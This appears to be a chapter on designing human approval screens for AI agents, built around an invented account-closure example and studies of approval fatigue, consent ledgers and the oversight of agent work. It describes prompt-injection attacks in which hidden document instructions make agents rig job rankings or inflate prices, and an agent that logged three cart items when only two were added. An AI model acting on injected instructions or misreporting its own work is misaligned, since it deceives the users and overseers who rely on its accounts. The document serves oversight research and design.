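If this rule applied to every fact in the system, approvals would be unusable, because something in a database of 52,000 accounts is always changing. The company has to choose which changes count. A change to the list, the number of files or anyone's refund should count, but a new customer elsewhere in the database shouldn't.

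A customer could still log in between the final check and the start of the deletion. The runtime can close this gap by checking and deleting in one database transaction, which prevents other changes to those accounts until the transaction finishes. The refunds happen outside the database, so they need their own check.

The runtime also has to handle lost replies. If it executes the closure but the connection fails before the agent gets the reply, the agent will probably try again. In the dashboard example from Biometric Update, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The same approach would let the support agent confirm the closure without repeating it.

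Finally, the runtime should record what happened. The slides describe a receipt that includes the approval, the rechecked conditions, and the predicted and observed effects. If the preview showed that 4,960 files would be deleted and the system deleted 5,100, someone should find out why. Tsipursky also recommends recording the version of the request that appeared on the screen, because otherwise nobody can later establish what the manager knew when she agreed.

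### The finished screen

For the account closure, the runtime can now combine its findings in one screen. It uses the narrower key, which it creates only after approval:

```
CLOSE 1,240 TRIAL ACCOUNTS
Requested by the support agent

CHANGES
  38 accounts belong to paying customers    [view]
  Close 1,240 accounts                      [view all]
  Delete 4,960 files, 410 from those 38 accounts
  Email 1,240 customers

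RECOVERY
  Files:     nobody can restore them
  Emails:    nobody can recall them
  Accounts:  an administrator can reopen them
             for 30 days
  Refunds:   the company can give back the credit,
             but customers may keep the money

COST
  Refunds:   $14,880
  Budget:    $5,000
  Excess:    $9,880

NOT DETERMINED
  The closure sends 1,240 notices to the partner.
  Nobody has checked what they contain or what the
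  partner does with them.

CREDENTIAL
  Temporary key for these 1,240 accounts only

AGENT'S EXPLANATION, NOT VERIFIED           [show]

Approval would cover one run within 10 minutes.
It lapses if the accounts, files or refunds change.

[Refuse]  [Leave out the 38]  [Ask someone else]
[Approve: unavailable while over budget]
```

The screen shows the changes first because the other sections are hard to understand without them. That section lists the 38 paying customers before the total of 1,240 accounts. The manager expects to close many inactive accounts, so the total is unlikely to surprise her, but finding paying customers among them is a reason to stop.

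The recovery section comes next because a mistake is more serious if it can't be undone. That section starts with the files because nobody can restore them. If "an administrator can reopen them for 30 days" came first, the approver might assume that everything else was as easy to reverse.

Cost comes next because it is simpler to judge and the budget already prevents the call from running. The unknown effects have their own heading so that they don't look like footnotes to the cost or the changes. They come before the buttons because the manager may want to phone the partner before she decides.

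The approval screen shows the credential near the end because the key's narrow scope leaves the approver nothing to correct. If the runtime could use only the agent's usual key, the credential section should move to the top, with a warning that the key can delete any of 52,000 accounts.

The screen puts the agent's explanation last and keeps it collapsed, so the approver sees the runtime's findings first. It omits the digest because a person can't judge anything from a string of 64 characters, and the runtime can compare it without her help.

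This order is a matter of judgment. Kodathala and colleagues kept the layout of their page fixed, so their results can't show whether another order would work better.

The buttons give the manager more choices than yes and no. Tsipursky recommends letting approvers ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority, which would suit the question about the partner. If she selects "Leave out the 38", the runtime creates a new call with a new digest, repeats the preview and shows her a new screen listing 1,202 accounts, 4,550 files and $14,424 in refunds. That is still over budget, so the approve button remains unavailable.

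## Whether people decide better when consequences are shown

The finished screen protects the 38 paying customers only if the manager reads it and changes her answer because of it. Most of the evidence on how people answer approval requests comes from much plainer screens than hers.

### How people answer ordinary prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how often people catch a dangerous one. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were part of an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

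The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having a person check its approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If it appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click, which would exaggerate the decline.

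Anthropic's post doesn't reproduce the prompts or mention any description of what the commands would do. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to the text of a command, and it can't show whether the testers would have refused more often if the prompt had listed the files they were about to lose.

The testers may also have been less careful than a programmer would be with their own database, because none of their own work was at risk. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. It didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same test, although a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the independent test by Ji and colleagues, which used ambiguous requests, auto mode missed most of the actions it should have stopped.

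Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the agent's goal, and plans appear less often. But users may also reject a plan because they want to adjust it, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands, so the gap can't be attributed to attention alone.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people approve many routine actions. Computer security researchers knew about the problem well before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite three examples. Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that few phone users noticed or understood the list of permissions shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in *Trained to Accept?* (2010) that people accepted consent requests without much thought when they looked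 like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design, which suggests that approval screens could be improved too.

Fatigue affects users' settings as well as their answers to individual prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

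Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command instead of its effects on files. Some reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. If that is right, a company that shows consequences in its prompts also has to prompt people less often.

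People also approve harmful actions in short sessions, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which overreached. Participants who reviewed each action separately approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3%.

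Other participants in Yan's experiment first wrote four rules about what the agent could do. Among the first 94 participants, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when prompted. Participants then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them. Yan cautions that this doesn't prove the rules made people less careful, because the prompts covered only the actions that the rules had sent back to them.

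### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues directly tested whether a better approval screen improves decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were legitimate, and half would have broken the user's instructions.

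One scenario was the invoice case, in which the agent asks to send the auditor raw rows instead of summary totals. The interfaces showed progressively more:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The exact call added the tool's actual arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instructions and every recorded event, in time order.
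- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result of the action.

Hossain and colleagues designed the ledger's screen on four principles. It repeats the user's restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient from the monitor's record. It combines the history and the pending action in one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also links that statement to the supporting events and shows any gaps in the evidence.

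The statement didn't label the action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the action with the user's restriction. The test therefore measured whether people understood the consequence rather than whether they obeyed a warning.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median decision time | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds | 57.1% |
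| Exact call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds | 67.9% |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds | 76.7% |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the plain prompt, and about half of that reduction came from showing people the exact arguments. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 points.

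### Why the last improvement is uncertain

The log and the ledger differ by 10 decisions out of 120. Twenty people used each interface, and each decided on six unsafe requests, so one person could shift a group's result by up to 5 percentage points. A couple of unusually careless people in the log group, or unusually careful ones in the ledger group, could therefore have produced much of the gap.

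Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios, and estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). The result suggests that the ledger helps, but is also consistent with no effect or slight harm. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

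They published this kind of interval only for the comparison between the log and the ledger. The gap between the plain prompt and the ledger is much larger, at 30.8 points, and less likely to be due to chance.

The ledger didn't help when a request was unsafe because of a dependency that ran through several steps, such as a file made from a second file that was made from a third. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. The account closure has a shorter chain, since deleting an account deletes its files directly.

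### What the fuller screens cost

People who saw more information also refused more legitimate requests. The ledger group refused 17 of 120, compared with 10 in the plain-prompt group and 15 in the log group. The difference between the ledger and log groups is too small to interpret, but Hossain and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a meaningful loss of legitimate work.

The median decision also took about twice as long with the ledger as with the plain prompt, although it was about five seconds faster than with the log. Participants rated the ledger's workload at 43.0 on a 100-point scale and the plain prompt's at 27.3.

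These drawbacks grow when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe, and its reviewers behave like the people in the study. They would approve 55 of the unsafe requests with the plain prompt and 24 with the ledger. But with the ledger they would refuse about 580 more legitimate requests and, at the median times, spend about 47 more hours reading. The real result could be worse, because people who almost never see an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

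The account closure is different because the company puts the chance that the request is wrong at 50% and the loss at $8,000. If the fuller screen raised the manager's chance of catching the mistake from 45.0% to 75.8%, as the ledger did compared with the plain prompt, it would save an expected $1,232 (0.5 × 0.308 × $8,000). The few extra minutes she spent would cost far less. These catch rates come from volunteers judging invented scenarios, so the exact saving means little, but the comparison suggests that a company should use the full screen for its riskiest requests and let the gate handle routine ones.

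The study is also limited as evidence about the closure because the consequences in its ledger concern where data came from and where it would go. Hossain and colleagues didn't test a count of deleted files, a recovery deadline or a cost, which make up most of the manager's screen.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks before taking irreversible actions. Participants judged the agent's finished work rather than requests for approval, but they faced a similar problem because they had to find mistakes in the agent's account of what it had done.

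In the first of three small studies, 12 people used the existing interface, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. In one attempt to order a pizza, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the process looked reasonable. An approver could make the same mistake with the account closure, because "find inactive trial accounts, then close them" sounds reasonable even though it would close the accounts of 38 paying customers.

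For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants, all employees of a large technology company, checked some tasks with the old interface and some with the new one.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to judge, when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
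| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is about two more correct answers out of 48, which is no real evidence of an improvement. People found errors faster, although with so few participants the true difference in time could be zero. The clearest change was that people who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right.

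The green check marks beside the requirements may be part of the cause. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so when that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the screen still showed a check mark. The new interface made the agent's mistake easier to read and may also have made people more likely to believe it.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. The ledger took its facts from a separate monitor, and those facts were always correct in the study. Neither experiment shows what people would do if a trusted monitor made a mistake. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong summaries. For the closure, researchers could remove the line about paying customers from the preview and count how many managers open the list to check.

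### How rarely people notice a misled agent

When an attacker has misled the agent, the approver has to notice that something is wrong while thinking about a different task. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice. The study asked 303 people, most of them frequent users of language models, to complete three realistic tasks each with the help of an agent that an attack had compromised in every task. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate, but the agent had changed the ranking because of an instruction hidden in a document. In a travel task, the agent inflated one company's price to favour a competitor.

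Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Each participant had seen one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Attacks that participants noticed |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply from the agent | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Even these figures overstate how many participants noticed, because Li and colleagues counted "unsure" as noticing. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack. Before the tasks, about three-quarters were confident they could detect problems with AI.

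The interrupting alert worked best, but participants still missed three-quarters of the attacks when it appeared. It also depends on software that can recognise suspicious output, and if the software can do that, blocking the action may be safer. The comparison between warnings is less precise than the table suggests, because the paper gives the sizes of the three groups as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

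Knowing that a task was risky did little to help participants notice attacks. They rated a medical report as the task with the most serious potential consequences, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. Technical experts noticed slightly fewer attacks than other users. One explanation is that experts focused on the quality of the agent's work and assumed it was working honestly.

The result supports keeping text from a misled agent away from the top of the approval screen, since few people will recognise it as deceptive. But Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a problem during a task, not whether they would approve a specific harmful action. A manager who sees "38 accounts belong to paying customers" can refuse without suspecting an attack.

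### What users and developers ask for

Surveys and interviews can show what people want from an approval request, though not whether they would decide better if they got it.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 out of 5 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. One of those four was choosing which file to submit for a grade, which the researchers considered a more serious task. However, the student could still check the file before submitting it, while the agent sent the email without showing it to anyone first.

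The students mostly objected that the agent hadn't asked permission, since many thought the email itself was good. One had explicitly told the agent to send it and still expected a chance to review the final text. At the end, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. The email task differed from the others in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of another person seeing the result. An email to 1,240 customers is both irreversible and seen by other people.

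Professional developers have similar wishes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and asked what would persuade them to give an agent more freedom. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% called for more reliable work. Another 35% mentioned seeing what the agent does and why, 34% mentioned limits on what it can do, and 19% mentioned being able to undo its mistakes. (Many answers fitted more than one category.)

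Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's actions, 56.1% wanted finer controls, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. Interviewees also cared whether they could reverse an action. One relied on backups and version control, and preferred to carry out justified deletions personally. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether and how a person can undo the action.

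In the same survey, however, 42.1% admitted that they sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed. A record they don't have to read when approving an action may suit them better than a longer prompt.

People's descriptions of their own habits are weaker evidence than their observed decisions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands. These were different people in different settings, but the contrast suggests that a company shouldn't rely on its reviewers' assurances that they read every prompt.

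In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was almost as high (61%) among developers who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The reason can't be established from the survey. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

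Developers who examined a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to wave through destructive commands or access to sensitive files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues think the comparison may give people something concrete to check, and they recommend that agents preview which files or resources an action will change. They treat the benefit as a hypothesis and propose testing whether previews improve decisions or only increase confidence.

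### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes effective human oversight a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 of the Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers "high-risk" AI, which includes software for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. Developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

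- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it doesn't prescribe an approval screen. The main exception is for systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. With these systems, at least two qualified people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

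For agents, reversing an output is the hardest of these requirements to meet, because some actions are permanent. A person has to review those actions beforehand and understand what the agent is about to do, and a prompt that shows only a command helps little with that. A company that relied on such prompts would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective if its reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

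These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 probably doesn't cover the invented company's support agent, because closing trial accounts for inactivity isn't one of the listed uses. It would normally apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, and an employer using one would have until December 2027 to give recruiters a realistic chance of noticing that a hidden instruction had changed the ranking. Very few of Li and colleagues' participants noticed this.
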